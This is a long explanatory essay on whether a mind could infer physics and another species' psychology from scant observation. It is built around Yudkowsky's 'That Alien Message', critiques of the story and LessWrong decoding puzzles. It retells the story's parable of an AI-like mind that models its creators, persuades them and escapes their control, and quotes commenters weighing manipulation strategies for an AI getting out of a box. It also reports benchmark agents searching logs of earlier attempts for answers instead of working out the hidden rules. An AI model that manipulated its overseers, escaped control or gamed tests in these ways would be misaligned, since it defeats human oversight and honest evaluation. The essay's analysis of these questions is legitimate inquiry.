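# Whether a mind can infer another species' psychology from observation alone

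## The thought experiment and the question it raises

The question is how much a mind can learn about another species by watching alone. An observer, which may be a human, an alien or a machine, receives data about the species and tries to work out what its members perceive, believe and want. The observation is passive, meaning that the observer cannot influence the source of the data by asking questions or running tests. Biologists face a mild version of this problem when they film animals from a hide, and so would astronomers who picked up a signal from another civilisation. In the hardest version, the data are only a short video of an object falling to the ground, with no member of the species in view.

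Philosophers have long argued over related problems, such as how to interpret a language that nobody can translate, or whether animals have beliefs. The version with the video grew out of discussions of artificial intelligence, and most of it comes from *That Alien Message*, a short story that the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky posted online on 22 May 2008.

### The story

Yudkowsky sets the thought experiment on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on the present scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one every 1,005 milliseconds, each brightening or dimming by a factor of exactly 256. Through telescopes on Earth the timing is regular, but from high orbit the changes look less well synchronised. People read the sequence of brightenings and dimmings as a string of bits, at roughly one bit a second. The more careful scientists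 object that the word "message" assumes a good deal about the cause, and that anyone able to make stars flicker could surely have found an easier way to communicate.

The second group of 32 bits differs from the first in only 7 places, so the string is neither random nor compressed. At the 16,385th bit, after less than five hours, the string starts to almost repeat itself. A picture sent row by row would produce this repetition if each row had 512 cells of 32 bits (32 × 512 = 16,384) and looked much like the row above it. The flickering lasts a month and a half and stops after 256 rows, for a total of 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits. This is about half a megabyte, less than an ordinary phone photograph.

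After years of work, two theories remain. In one, the picture is a flat projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another (3+2). In the other, the picture encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step under a fixed rule. To check themselves, the researchers occasionally give brilliant students only the first 32 rows and see how well the students' models predict the other 224.

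A second picture arrives ten years after the first. Its first 128 bits almost settle which theory is right, because they fit small movements of the objects in the 3+2 space and look nothing like what the leading automaton theories would produce next. The third picture, ten years later, forces a major revision because it carries information about accelerations, which can't be calculated directly from fewer than three snapshots. The fourth adds little, and the fifth, sixth and seventh look almost exactly as expected. By then the humans have an incomplete outline of the physics of another universe. They learned most of it from the first four pictures, which total about two megabytes.

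The humans begin to learn about the aliens' psychology much later. After millennia of further pictures, they see that some of the objects are extending tentacles, moving other objects and making signs. The aliens are trying to teach them the word "rock". The aliens teach so slowly because they have badly underrated the humans, who take this as a hint that the aliens are not very bright. Evolutionary psychologists then sketch a history that could have produced such creatures (asexual, with occasional exchanges of genes and brain content) and begin to guess how their minds work and how to persuade them. The aliens take another million years to explain how to signal back. In the end the humans outwit the aliens and escape from their control.

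The humans in this parable stand for an AI, and the aliens for the people who built it. In the story, three alien days last half a billion years on Earth, so one alien second lasts more than nineteen centuries. Yudkowsky gives the humans very little data and almost endless time to think about it.

### What the story claims

Midway through the story, Yudkowsky states a moral about physics. He argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. His example is a "Bayesian superintelligence", a reasoner of far more than human ability that weighs evidence as probability theory prescribes, watching an apple fall through a webcam. By the third frame, he claims, it would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis, though it might still rank Newton's mechanics higher. It might even think of general relativity from the first frame, if that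 frame showed a bent blade of grass. A summary that readers reposted in 2012, in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, makes the more modest claim that a huge team of physicists and cryptographers could deduce principles "on the order of Galilean gravity" from a frame or two.

The passage about the apple doesn't concern minds, and critics have disputed even its claim about physics. The humans in the plot do infer psychology, but they have far more evidence than an apple. They see bodies in motion, receive a lesson, and know that somebody chose to signal with the stars. In the comments, readers discussed a video showing only a falling rock and disagreed over whether a viewer could infer any psychology from it.

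The plot cannot settle that disagreement because its author decided in advance which theories would turn out right. It is more useful for showing how many different things "learning about their psychology" might mean.

### What there is to infer, and from what

The debate tends to run together at least five questions about a target species and its world:

- What are the laws of physics there? In the story this is what the first seven pictures are good for.
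- What are the species' circumstances? These include its planet, its surroundings, its technology and its evolutionary past.
- What can its members sense and do?
- What do they believe, and what are they after?
- How would one particular individual respond to one particular message?

Being able to infer a universe's physics from video does not guarantee being able to predict how its inhabitants will reply to a message. Every object in a universe obeys its physics, so almost any video provides some evidence about that physics. A reply depends on who receives the message, what has happened to them and what mood they are in, and a video of a falling apple may contain no evidence about any of these. Anyone who hopes to persuade others to let them out of a box needs to predict those replies, or at least have good odds of predicting them correctly.

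Even a species' senses are harder to infer than they seem. Early in the story, people notice that each 32-bit cell splits into four groups of 8 bits. They take the groups for colours and conclude that the aliens are tetrachromats, with four kinds of colour receptor where most humans have three. Later analysis undermines this, because the supposed colours affect how neighbouring cells relate to one another, which surface colour alone would not do. Yudkowsky's imagined civilisation, despite its great intelligence, had mistaken a feature of the file format for evidence about the aliens' eyes.

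The kind of data the observer gets also matters. A scene without the species, like the falling object, gives the least information, although somebody built the camera and chose the scene, and those choices may leave traces. Watching members of the species act gives more. Interaction, in which the observer acts, asks or changes something and records the response, gives the most.

The humans cannot influence the lesson about the rock, so it counts as passive observation, but the aliens designed it for a pupil to understand. It would be much harder to learn from overhearing two aliens talk about rocks. Yudkowsky also leaves it unclear how much of their knowledge of alien minds the humans gained before they could reply. They make their first guesses and plans while they can only watch, but his later summary combines learning the aliens' psychology and persuading them into one half-hour of alien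 time. The story is therefore not a clear example, even a fictional one, of passive observation succeeding.

An ideal observer has unlimited computation and can consider every explanation at once. No such observer exists, but the concept is useful for working out what the data could support in principle. Real observers are bounded, meaning they can think of only some explanations and test only some of those. What a bounded observer can infer depends heavily on how much it already knows, which may be a great deal or almost nothing.

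The humans in the story are bounded observers, but they already have physics, mathematics, cryptography and a theory of evolution before the first star flickers. Early commenters on *That Alien Message* raised this point. One argued that Einstein's mind could work as it did only because it had received rich experience since birth, and that a copy of him on a fast computer, shown one frame every decade, would go mad. Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this objection in the text, where he maintains that minds that had never seen a solid object projected onto a flat surface would still invent the mathematics of projection. That is a reasonable claim about mathematics, but it is much less clear what would take the place of evolutionary psychology in a mind that had never met an animal.

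Another commenter replied that an AI with read-only access to the internet could draw on all of humanity's accumulated knowledge. That is true, but this scenario changes the data as well as the observer. The internet is full of people describing what they want, so an AI that has read it has already observed the target species extensively.

### The vocabulary of Bayesian inference

Most of the argument uses a few terms from probability theory. An observer's hypothesis space is the set of explanations it can consider. For the first picture in the story, this set includes projections from spaces of various dimensions and a large family of cellular automata. The observer's prior is the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing the data. For example, a researcher who finds the two surviving theories equally good before the second picture arrives gives them even odds.

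Bayesian updating is the rule for revising those probabilities afterwards. For two hypotheses A and B and data D, it reads:

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)}$$

The left side is the odds after the data, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the data are under A than under B. Suppose, for illustration, that the projection theory gives each bit that arrives a probability of 0.9 and the automaton theory gives it 0.5. Each bit then has a likelihood ratio of 1.8. The ratios for ten bits multiply to about 357, so even odds become about 357 to 1.

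When the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, the odds don't change. If an honest species and a deceitful one would be equally likely to send the same video of a falling object, the observer learns nothing about which one sent it, even after watching it a thousand times. Updating also can't make an explanation outside the hypothesis space more probable, because its probability starts at zero and multiplication leaves it there.

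Several hypotheses usually fit the same data equally well, and inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour some of them over others. Asked to continue 1, 2, 4, 8, most people say 16, but the formula (n³ + 5n + 6)/6, counting n from zero, gives the same four numbers and then 15. The researchers in the story show their bias when they judge that the complicated models somebody has fitted to the entire sequence are probably worthless.

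A bias towards simplicity can be defined exactly using description length, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very short description because a one-line loop can produce them. For a million coin tosses, the shortest program is almost certainly not much shorter than the list of tosses.

Solomonoff induction, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, combines these parts into an ideal observer. The observer considers every computable hypothesis. Each extra bit in a hypothesis's program halves its prior probability, so a hypothesis whose program is ten bits shorter starts out 1,024 times as probable. The observer then updates these probabilities on the evidence. No computer can carry out this procedure, because no general method can tell which programs will produce an output and which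 will run forever. Yudkowsky uses it to show the upper limit on what an observer could infer. He suggests imagining that we simulate every universe with simple physics and look for those that contain an Earth whose stars flicker in the observed order. The message is evidence for whatever those universes tend to have in common, with simpler universes given more weight.

He does accept that, on average, one more bit cannot eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Suppose each hypothesis definitely predicts the next bit, and those that predict a 1 hold a share p of the probability. With probability p the bit is a 1 and a share p survives; otherwise a share 1 − p survives. The expected surviving share is therefore p² + (1 − p)², which is never less than one half. A surprising bit can eliminate much more than half. If p is one eighth and the bit is a 1, seven eighths of the probability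 is eliminated, but that happens only one time in eight, and the average loss is about 22 per cent.

Each perfectly informative bit halves the number of remaining hypotheses, so thirty bits can single out one hypothesis among a billion. Each picture contains four million bits but conveys far fewer bits of information, because the pictures are highly redundant and a redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version would.

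Yudkowsky's remaining condition, which matters most for psychology, is that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity with which it has zero correlation across the worlds the observer thinks probable. (Strictly, the condition should be statistical independence, because two quantities can have zero correlation and still carry information about each other.) He complains that people hear "bounded" and imagine a bound of everyday size, when the power output of a supernova is bounded too. That is a fair complaint about the total information in the data, but a video could contain a vast amount of information about gravity and optics and almost none about whether the person holding the camera keeps promises.

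### An earlier story in which decoding fails

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem told the pessimistic version of this story forty years before Yudkowsky. In his novel *His Master's Voice* (1968), physicists detect a neutrino signal that comes from a point near the star Alpha Canis Minoris and repeats every 416 hours. *Voice of the (SF) Master* (Ćirković, 2021) recounts how a secret Cold War project tries to decipher it and mostly fails. One theory put to the researchers is that the signal has no sender and comes from a natural astrophysical process. Yudkowsky's careful scientists raise a similar doubt on the first night, but unlike Lem's researchers, the humans in his story get past it.

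The philosopher Simons (2021), in *A Philosophy of First Contact*, attributes the failure to missing categories. The scientists lack the right questions, so they cannot begin to get the right answers. Lem's narrator mocks the "myth of our cognitive universality", the belief that humans are ready to understand whatever reaches them from space, and compares the signal to "the plan of a cathedral sent to australopithecines". In Bayesian terms, the true explanation lies outside the scientists' hypothesis space, so they cannot find it however carefully they test the hypotheses they have.

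The AI pioneer Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, gives a reason to think the gap might be narrower. He expects aliens to think in ways similar to ours because all problem-solvers face the same limits of space, time and materials. If so, an observer knows something about any intelligent species before receiving any data. But Minsky calls his arguments "very weak", and he assumes the aliens are motivated to cooperate, which takes one of their goals for granted.

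Besides their problem with categories, Lem's scientists have no new data to wait for once they have recorded the signal, because it repeats. Yudkowsky's humans get a new picture every ten years and can reject any theory that fails to predict it. This works very well for theories of how objects move, but the early pictures are hardly any test of theories about what the senders believe or want. The humans have to wait millennia for a picture that tests those, in which a tentacled creature picks up a rock.

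## What a video of a falling object reveals about physics

Before the apple can teach anyone about gravity, it has to pass through a camera and into a file, and the file limits how much there is to learn. Information theory has its own form of the limit that Yudkowsky grants on what one more bit can do. If an observer gives the next bit a probability p of being a 1, then the average information it gains by seeing that bit is at most

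$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is exactly one bit when p is a half and less for any other value. When p is one eighth, it is about 0.54 bits. A bit that the observer could have predicted with certainty provides no information.

Patterns make data predictable, so each symbol can convey less information. Quanta Magazine (2022) reports that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put English at 2.62 bits per letter, against 4.7 if every letter were equally likely. Video is usually far more repetitive than English. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, who published a long critique of the apple passage in 2023, gives an extreme example of repetitive video, a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on. He also asks what frame 2,001 of a falling apple could add to the first 2,000.

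The total also has to be divided among the things an observer might want to know. Mutual information is the average number of bits an observer learns about one thing by knowing another, and a video can have high mutual information with the lighting in a room and none with the strength of gravity. A webcam that records 640 by 480 pixels at 24 bits each produces about 7.4 million raw bits per frame, or 22 million for three frames. The apple's height, to the nearest pixel, is one of 480 rows, which is less than 9 bits per frame and under 27 bits for all three. That could still single out one possibility among 110 million, but nearly everything else in the file concerns light, texture, the background and the camera.

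### Reading the file

The observer starts with a string of zeros and ones and has to work out that it is a picture. This is fairly easy if the picture is uncompressed, because the string almost repeats itself from row to row, as it does in *That Alien Message*. People in the story also notice that fewer bits change between neighbouring cells in a row than between a cell and the one below it. They work out how the bits represent numbers by looking for the code that makes neighbouring cells most similar.

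A sender can make this easier by choosing the message's length. The message that astronomers sent from the Arecibo radio telescope in 1974 had 1,679 bits. Because 1,679 is the product of two primes, 23 and 73, those are the only side lengths that arrange the bits in a rectangle with more than one row and more than one column. Science News' *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math* reports that a newer mathematical method can find the number and size of a message's dimensions by looking for order in the bits. People have also practised on invented messages. *René Heller's SETI Decrypt Challenge*, by collinsmark, describes one of 1,902,341 bits, which is 7 × 359 × 757, and reports that 47 teams decoded it.

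Webcam files are designed for software that already knows their format. Ordinary video formats discard detail and store many frames as changes to other frames, so the file contains no simple grid of pixels. Good compression removes the repetitions that someone trying to decode the file would look for, and encryption makes a file look like noise to anyone without the key. In his critique, titotal sets this problem aside and assumes the AI can see the pictures.

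In 2022, members of LessWrong, the web forum that hosts Yudkowsky's story, argued about whether real, bounded observers could manage this step, and some decided to try it. On 27 June, one member posted an unlabelled file of 16,760 bytes, with a cover story about a friend at NASA. The member gave readers about two weeks to describe the process that had produced the file, and they did it in two days.

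Their first breakthrough came when one reader split the file into 64-bit blocks and read each as a floating-point number, the standard format computers use to store decimals. The resulting list began 1.3, 2.1, −0.5, 0.65, which was much too tidy to be chance. Others noticed that numbers often came in pairs with opposite signs. The eventual solver saw that some numbers were half of an earlier one, as 0.65 is half of 1.3.

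The program that generated the file starts with the first three numbers and reads along the list, looking at the next two numbers, x and y. If either is above 2 or below −2, it adds half of x to the end of the list and moves on one place. Otherwise it adds xy + 1, x − y and y − x to the end and moves on two places. For example, −0.5 and 0.65 give 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15. The solver's short script reproduced the file exactly.

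The organiser counted this as a point in favour of intelligence, but also thought the puzzle was too easy. The "aliens" had used a number format found in practically every computer on Earth. The file also recorded every step of the process, whereas a camera takes a few measurements of a much larger world. *Challenge*, a harder sequel, again asked readers to find the short program that generated a binary file, but this program took nearly ten minutes to run on its maker's laptop.

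A sceptic in the same argument made a file that was closer to a photograph. He passed a picture through a simulated camera sensor, added random noise, and wrapped the result in a made-up transmission format with headers and check bits. One reader worked out the check bits, the 24-bit values and the mosaic of colour filters, and recovered a picture of a lump of bismuth. The reader also found traces of JPEG compression that the sceptic hadn't known were there.

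I find the arithmetic of that solution more informative than the picture.

The shortest description the reader could estimate was 741,809 bytes long, and 465,255 of those bytes, about 63 per cent, only stored random noise. The reader added that such a description would contain useful facts about the file format but no useful model of the bismuth. With only one picture to explain, a model of a solid object would have added more bits to the description than it removed.

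### From coloured cells to an acceleration

Once the observer has a grid, it finds that each cell holds three numbers, which tend to rise and fall together. It could reasonably guess that three detectors are measuring related things. Guessing that those things are colours of light is harder. One clue is that a simple lens bends different colours by different amounts, so edges in one channel are slightly offset from the same edges in another. The offset suggests that whatever is being measured bends on its way to the detectors, but it doesn't reveal any wavelengths.

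titotal accepts that an AI could work out from two frames that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object. If the apple turns slightly between the frames, patterns near the middle of the red patch move further than patterns near its edge, and the distances vary smoothly in between. Some patterns vanish at one edge while new ones appear at the opposite edge, and none of this happens outside the patch. A rotating three-dimensional object projected onto a flat picture explains all of these changes.

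The third frame makes acceleration visible. Take a camera that records 30 frames a second, and call the distances the apple has fallen in three successive frames y₁, y₂ and y₃. The change in its movement from one interval to the next is the second difference:

$$(y_3 - y_2) - (y_2 - y_1) = g\,(\Delta t)^2 = \frac{9.81}{900}\ \text{m} \approx 1.1\ \text{cm}$$

An apple released at the first frame has fallen 5.45 mm by the second and 21.8 mm by the third. It moves 5.45 mm in the first interval and 16.35 mm in the next, a difference of 10.9 mm, or about 11 pixels if each pixel covers 1 mm. The difference would be the same if the apple were already moving at the first frame, because its starting speed cancels out.

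This effect is large enough to see easily on a cheap camera, although rounding each position to the nearest pixel could turn the 11 into anything from 9 to 12. The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* is too optimistic in having its physicists arrive at constant acceleration after one or two frames. Two positions give only one speed, so you can't work out how the speed changes unless motion blur shows the speed within each frame. Three frames still can't show that the acceleration is constant, because some combination of starting point, speed and constant acceleration always fits three positions exactly. Testing whether it is constant takes at least a fourth frame.

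Units are a harder problem, because the observer doesn't know how long a frame lasts or how much of the world a pixel covers. It has learned that the object accelerates at 11 pixels per frame squared, but not that this is 9.81 metres per second squared. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, a camera running at 12 frames a second would record the same 11 pixels. The sceptics on LessWrong gave a similar example of a 1,209,600-byte file, which could hold 302,400 four-byte readings from a pressure sensor or 241,920 five-byte records that each combine a time with a reading. Someone who worked out which it held would still not know whether the readings were in kilopascals or pounds per square inch.

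### Which forces fit the fall

Measuring the acceleration doesn't establish a law of gravity. titotal lists several explanations that would produce the same video. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be in a spaceship that is accelerating steadily. The objects might have some hidden property, like electric charge, that draws them to the ground. Things in this universe might also accelerate unless something stops them. titotal includes Newton's explanation, that masses attract each other, but the video doesn't support it any more than the others.

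Philosophers call this underdetermination: the data fit several incompatible hypotheses. In the Bayesian terms introduced earlier, the likelihood ratio between any two of these explanations is practically 1, so watching the video barely changes the observer's odds. More footage of the same kind wouldn't help much. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. At a webcam's resolution, the object's acceleration in pixels per frame squared is identifiable, but the cause of that acceleration is not.

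titotal goes further and argues that falling apples look like evidence against Newton.

 

Two falling apples in the same shot accelerate at the same rate in the same direction and don't visibly move towards each other. An observer who has never heard of the Earth would naturally conclude that apples don't attract each other.

They do, but far too weakly to see. For two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart, Newton's law gives

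$$F = \frac{G m^2}{r^2} = \frac{6.67\times10^{-11}\times 0.01}{0.25} \approx 2.7\times10^{-12}\ \text{N}$$

Dividing by the mass of one apple, 0.1 kg, gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². titotal gives 2 × 10⁻¹² for both the force and the acceleration, so he seems to have forgotten to divide by the mass, and his acceleration is too small by a factor of more than ten. For the same reason, his estimate that the apples would take five days to collide in empty space should be a little over one day. His conclusion still holds, because each apple moves only about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, roughly a millionth of a pixel in the example above. He puts the force of a gentle breeze on an apple at 0.02 N, about seven billion times stronger than the attraction.

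titotal argues that averaging over an enormous number of videos wouldn't cancel out the effect of wind, because wind isn't random in the required way. Two apples side by side change the flow of air around them, and could drift together for that reason alone. Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed a torsion balance, lead balls of about 160 kg, and an enclosure to keep out draughts, and ordinary videos don't record those conditions.

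An observer could still think of Newton's theory and suppose that a huge mass lies outside the picture. titotal thinks simplicity counts against this, because the mass would have to be some 25 orders of magnitude greater than anything in view. That seems too strong, since a short program can contain a very large number, and an observer that has inferred a three-dimensional space has no reason to think the universe stops at the edge of the frame. Readers made a similar point about the inverse-square law, which is a natural guess in three dimensions because an influence that spreads evenly is diluted over the surface of a growing sphere. These are reasons to consider the theory, but to confirm it the observer would have to see gravity weaken with distance, and over a one-metre fall near the ground gravity changes by about three parts in ten million.

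Near the start of the critique, titotal asks readers to study a picture of an apple and a picture of grass and consider how a superintelligence might derive general relativity from them. At the end of his review of the evidence, he reveals that both are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. An observer that inferred either theory from the pictures would have been wrong about the process that made them. He argues that an observer that suspects a simulation should expect the simplest rules that could produce the pictures, since nobody would program curved spacetime to animate an apple.

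Defenders of Yudkowsky had two answers. One was that he clearly meant a real webcam, so any conclusion would depend on the pictures being real. The other was that even a fake apple has a maker, who lives somewhere. The first answer is fair, but it requires the observer to assume the pictures are real, because a good enough fake would look the same.

### Whether relativity would come up at all

Much of this critique targets a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. titotal reads him as saying that three frames would put Newtonian gravity near the top of the ranking of hypotheses, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would give general relativity a fairly high probability. In the story, relativity only has to be under consideration. On that reading, the frames' inability to confirm relativity doesn't refute his claim.

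The weaker claim also has a problem. A Solomonoff observer considers every computable hypothesis, including any computable version of general relativity, before it sees a single frame, so the video of the apple doesn't add the theory to its hypotheses. The claim is more substantial for a bounded observer, which has to search a vast space of possibilities and would need something in the frames to make general relativity worth considering.

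A video of a falling object gives very little reason to look for a theory beyond Newton's. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity corrects Newton's predictions by about one part in a billion, which for a second difference of 11 pixels is about a hundred-millionth of a pixel. Historically, the differences showed up in astronomy. One was in the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, where titotal gives a discrepancy of 38 arcseconds per century. The usual figure is about 43, as in Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026). Astronomers had known about the discrepancy for decades before Einstein explained it. The bending of starlight by the Sun was a new prediction, twice the Newtonian estimate, and astronomers tested it at the eclipse of 1919.

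One reply is that relativity may not need much help from the data, because it is a simple theory. Einstein's field equation fits on one line:

$$G_{\mu\nu} = \frac{8\pi G}{c^4}\,T_{\mu\nu}$$

The left side of Einstein's field equation describes the curvature of spacetime, and the right side describes the matter and energy in it. A defender on LessWrong guessed that a program for the theory would take less than a kilobyte. Critics answered that the equation's short notation hides a lot of mathematics, and that anyone simulating a falling apple would just use a constant downward force. The defenders objected that this confuses how long a theory is to state with how slow it is to compute, and Solomonoff's prior penalises only length. Flat space may also look simpler to us than it is, because we learn it first and rarely count the bits needed to define it.

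Neither side calculated the theories' lengths, so we don't know which theory is shorter. This matters less than it seems, because if the likelihood ratio is 1, an observer whose prior favours relativity will still favour it after watching the apple fall, but only because of the prior.

The critique's own list of rival explanations contains a better argument for the weak claim. Einstein reached general relativity partly by noticing that a person in a closed, steadily accelerating box couldn't tell the acceleration from gravity. An observer who sees unequal apples fall at the same rate, and wonders whether the camera is in a spaceship, has taken the first step toward that theory. The observer would still need some reason to connect the idea with the speed of light and the geometry of spacetime.

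That reason might come from the light in the picture, and several readers thought the fall was the wrong place to look for it. Shadows show where the light comes from, and water droplets on the apple show how light bends. With enough detail, an observer might get from optics to Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity, magnetism and light, and from there to special relativity. This fits the bit count above, in which the apple's position accounts for fewer than 27 of the 22 million bits.

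But a webcam is a poor instrument for optics because it reduces the whole spectrum to three numbers per pixel. No one can reconstruct the spectrum from these without strong assumptions about its shape, and fine features such as the dark lines that hydrogen leaves in sunlight disappear. titotal adds that even if the AI recovered the spectrum of a glowing body, it would need to know about temperature to make sense of it. Grass is similarly hard to interpret, since its shape depends on its density and the internal structure of its cells, and the video shows neither. The extra bits do contain information, but it is spread over many unknowns at once.

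Better data wouldn't always settle the matter either. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the effect of the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium thought to carry light, and didn't find it. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that moving objects shrink in the direction of travel by just enough to hide the effect. Einstein's special relativity explained the same result without the ether, so even a specially built experiment left physicists with two theories.

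### The cost of connecting laws to pictures

The argument about short equations leaves out most of what a hypothesis has to contain. The laws of physics don't predict any pixels by themselves. A hypothesis also needs a bridge rule, which describes how the hypothesized world produces the observer's data. In this case the bridge rule has to specify a planet, an apple, a light source, a camera, the direction the camera points, and a file format. A reader of the critique argued that all this takes far more bits than the laws do.

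For a hypothesis that explains a video exactly, the length that counts is a sum:

$$L = L_{\text{laws}} + L_{\text{bridge}} + L_{\text{remainder}}$$

The last term covers everything the hypothesis doesn't predict, such as noise. Solomonoff induction counts a bit the same whether it describes the laws, the bridge, or this unpredicted remainder. It can therefore rank strange laws with a simple bridge above true laws with a complex one. For example, a program that moves a red patch down a flat grid, 11 pixels faster in each frame, has false laws and almost no bridge.

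One defender thought that the bridge might fit into a megabyte, which he considered small. A megabyte is small compared with a long film, but not compared with three frames. The 22 million raw bits in the webcam example are about 2.8 megabytes, and if ordinary compression shrinks them to a tenth (an assumption for illustration), the whole video takes up less than 0.3 megabytes. For a video that short, a program that just stores the compressed pictures and prints them is shorter than one that contains the true physics and a megabyte of bridge. The bismuth file had the same problem on a smaller scale.

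A longer video can favor the model of a physical world. Much of the bridge has to be specified only once, because the same camera films every frame, while a good model of the scene shortens the description further with each new thing it predicts. Over an hour of varied footage, a model of a solid three-dimensional world might save many times the length it adds. An hour of identical apples would help less, because it would mostly repeat itself. The defender thought a gigabyte of video would plausibly be enough for an ideal reasoner, but said that a proper answer would require estimates of how complex the laws and bridges are, which no one in the exchange produced. It is also unclear whether a physical computer could search through enough programs to find the right one, even if that program is short.

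Three frames are therefore probably not enough even for an ideal observer, but this doesn't refute Yudkowsky's broader point. Humans watching a film don't extract everything in it, and the data could allow an observer to infer far more than they do.

### Machines that rediscover physics

Researchers have built programs that look for physical laws in data, and some of the results sound close to the apple story. BBC Science Focus describes a 2009 system at Cornell University that learned laws such as Newton's second law from the motion of a pendulum. In 2018 a group at MIT gave an "AI physicist" a bouncing ball in several simulated worlds, and it worked out the laws of each one. The physicist Max Tegmark and his student Silviu-Marian Udrescu took 100 equations from Richard Feynman's textbook lectures and fed data generated from them to a neural network. According to Deccan Herald, the network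 recovered all 100 equations.

These programs started with much more than the observer with the webcam. Tegmark and Udrescu generated their data from the formulas that the program had to find. The Cornell system received positions and velocities, so people had already turned pictures into physical quantities. They had also chosen a heavy pendulum and short runs, which kept the effect of air resistance small, and told the program to look for quantities that stay constant. When someone on LessWrong offered this as support for the apple passage, a sceptic compared it to supplying 89 of the 90 bits in the right hypothesis and then being impressed that the machine found the last one. Yudkowsky agreed that the result did not support what he had said.

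El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) reports a more recent proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to train an AI system on all human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis expects a system to pass within a decade. This would be a remarkable achievement, but the system would start with far more than a video of a falling object. Human knowledge in 1911 already included special relativity, Riemann's geometry, the puzzle of Mercury's orbit and Einstein's own early papers on gravity and acceleration.

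AI Productivity describes a smaller experiment of this kind, using a language model whose training data excluded physics from after 1900. Its training included about 2,600 older physics texts, by scientists such as Newton, Faraday and Maxwell, and some 53,000 questions and answers. Testers gave it observations that had led to quantum mechanics and relativity, including the way light knocks electrons out of metal. The model had flashes of insight but no real understanding. Monitor.hr's *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina* likewise reports failure for Machina Mirabilis, a similar project, and notes that AI can predict the motion of planets perfectly while still missing the deeper laws. The failure is weak evidence about a superintelligence, since this was a small model trained on old books. But it failed even though the testers, who knew the answers, had picked out the revealing observations beforehand.

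In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Google DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy argues more broadly that language models can find patterns and are quickly mastering formal proof, but lack a way to invent new explanations. His main example is general relativity, because Einstein had so little data that compressing it could hardly have produced the theory. The Decoder reports that he concedes a language model could probably derive the theory if given Einstein's assumptions.

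His example supports both sides. If Einstein managed with scarce data, then a shortage of data isn't always what holds discovery back, which was Yudkowsky's original complaint. But Einstein's data were scarce only in the sense that few observations contradicted Newton. He could rely on two centuries of experiments that had established what any new theory had to reproduce.

Today's AI systems are much better at calculation than this debate might suggest. A Russian news report, *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), describes a test of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading expert nearly a day. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra solved 49, and in several cases its answers exposed mistakes in the physicists' own solutions. The problems called for known methods, not new discoveries. Astra and every other model in the test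 failed to find the differential equation behind a given curve, a problem made harder by its ambiguous wording. Inferring physics from the path of a falling apple is quite a similar problem.

Some tests do require the machine to find unknown rules. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, reports on benchmarks in which AI agents investigate hidden simulated worlds. The agents can run experiments, which puts them in a better position than anyone watching a video. In early runs, when the logs of previous attempts were visible, some agents searched those instead of working out the rules themselves.

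## From physical circumstances to minds

An observer who learned everything possible from the video of the falling object would know about a rock, some air and a camera. Whether it could also learn anything about the people who made the video is a separate question, which readers of *That Alien Message* began arguing about in the comments soon after the story appeared in 2008.

### The exchange about the falling rock

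The discussion started when a commenter named Pearson proposed a test for any AI he built. He would show it a picture of bent grass, or three frames of a falling ball, and stop work on it if it came up with general relativity. He expected the test to be safe, provided that the AI couldn't also work out his psychology from so little.

Another commenter, Nick, doubted that an AI could deduce human psychology from a video of a falling rock. The video seemed to him equally likely to come from any number of alien species, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them would be near 1, however many bits the video contained. He still wouldn't have run the test unless he had proved he was right, which he didn't expect to do, or the world would otherwise blow up the next day.

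Marcello replied that Nick wasn't being creative enough. In five minutes he had thought of seven things the AI might learn: the strength of gravity, the density of the air, the minerals in the rock, the structure of the camera, the spectrum of the light source, the colours humans see, and the fact that humans use sight instead of sonar. He thought these together would tell the AI a lot about human psychology.

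A third commenter, Caledonian, objected that the list presupposes an AI that already knows about planets, gravitational fields, minerals, optics and human eyes. Marcello conceded that he had taken our universe for granted. He had meant to show that the video could help tell humans from aliens on another planet. He also thought that an observer could in principle try every possible body of background knowledge and keep the one that best explained the video, though nobody has the computing power to do this.

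Nick then accepted most of the list, except for chemistry, which he didn't think the AI could deduce unless only one theory of everything is consistent. But he thought the clues only concentrated the probability somewhat, and would "still radically underdetermine manipulation strategies". Oxygen-breathing creatures with three-colour vision, on a planet of a given size, could have a wide variety of psychologies, unless evolution converged very strongly on one kind of mind. He gave that more than a negligible probability.

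Marcello and Nick were partly answering different questions. An observer with a catalogue of species that listed each one's planet, eyes and psychology could use Marcello's clues to find the entry for humans and look up their psychology. An observer without a catalogue would have to infer the psychology from the clues themselves, and Nick doubted that inference.

### What the clues would reveal about a mind

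A later commenter questioned whether the AI could get the clues. The video might be too coarse to show air resistance, and the camera angle might hide the rock's shape. Storing colour as amounts of red, green and blue loses the spectrum. To identify minerals, an AI that had never seen any would have to calculate their appearance from fundamental physics, without knowing the constants. These are good objections, but they leave open how much the AI could learn from each clue if it did get it.

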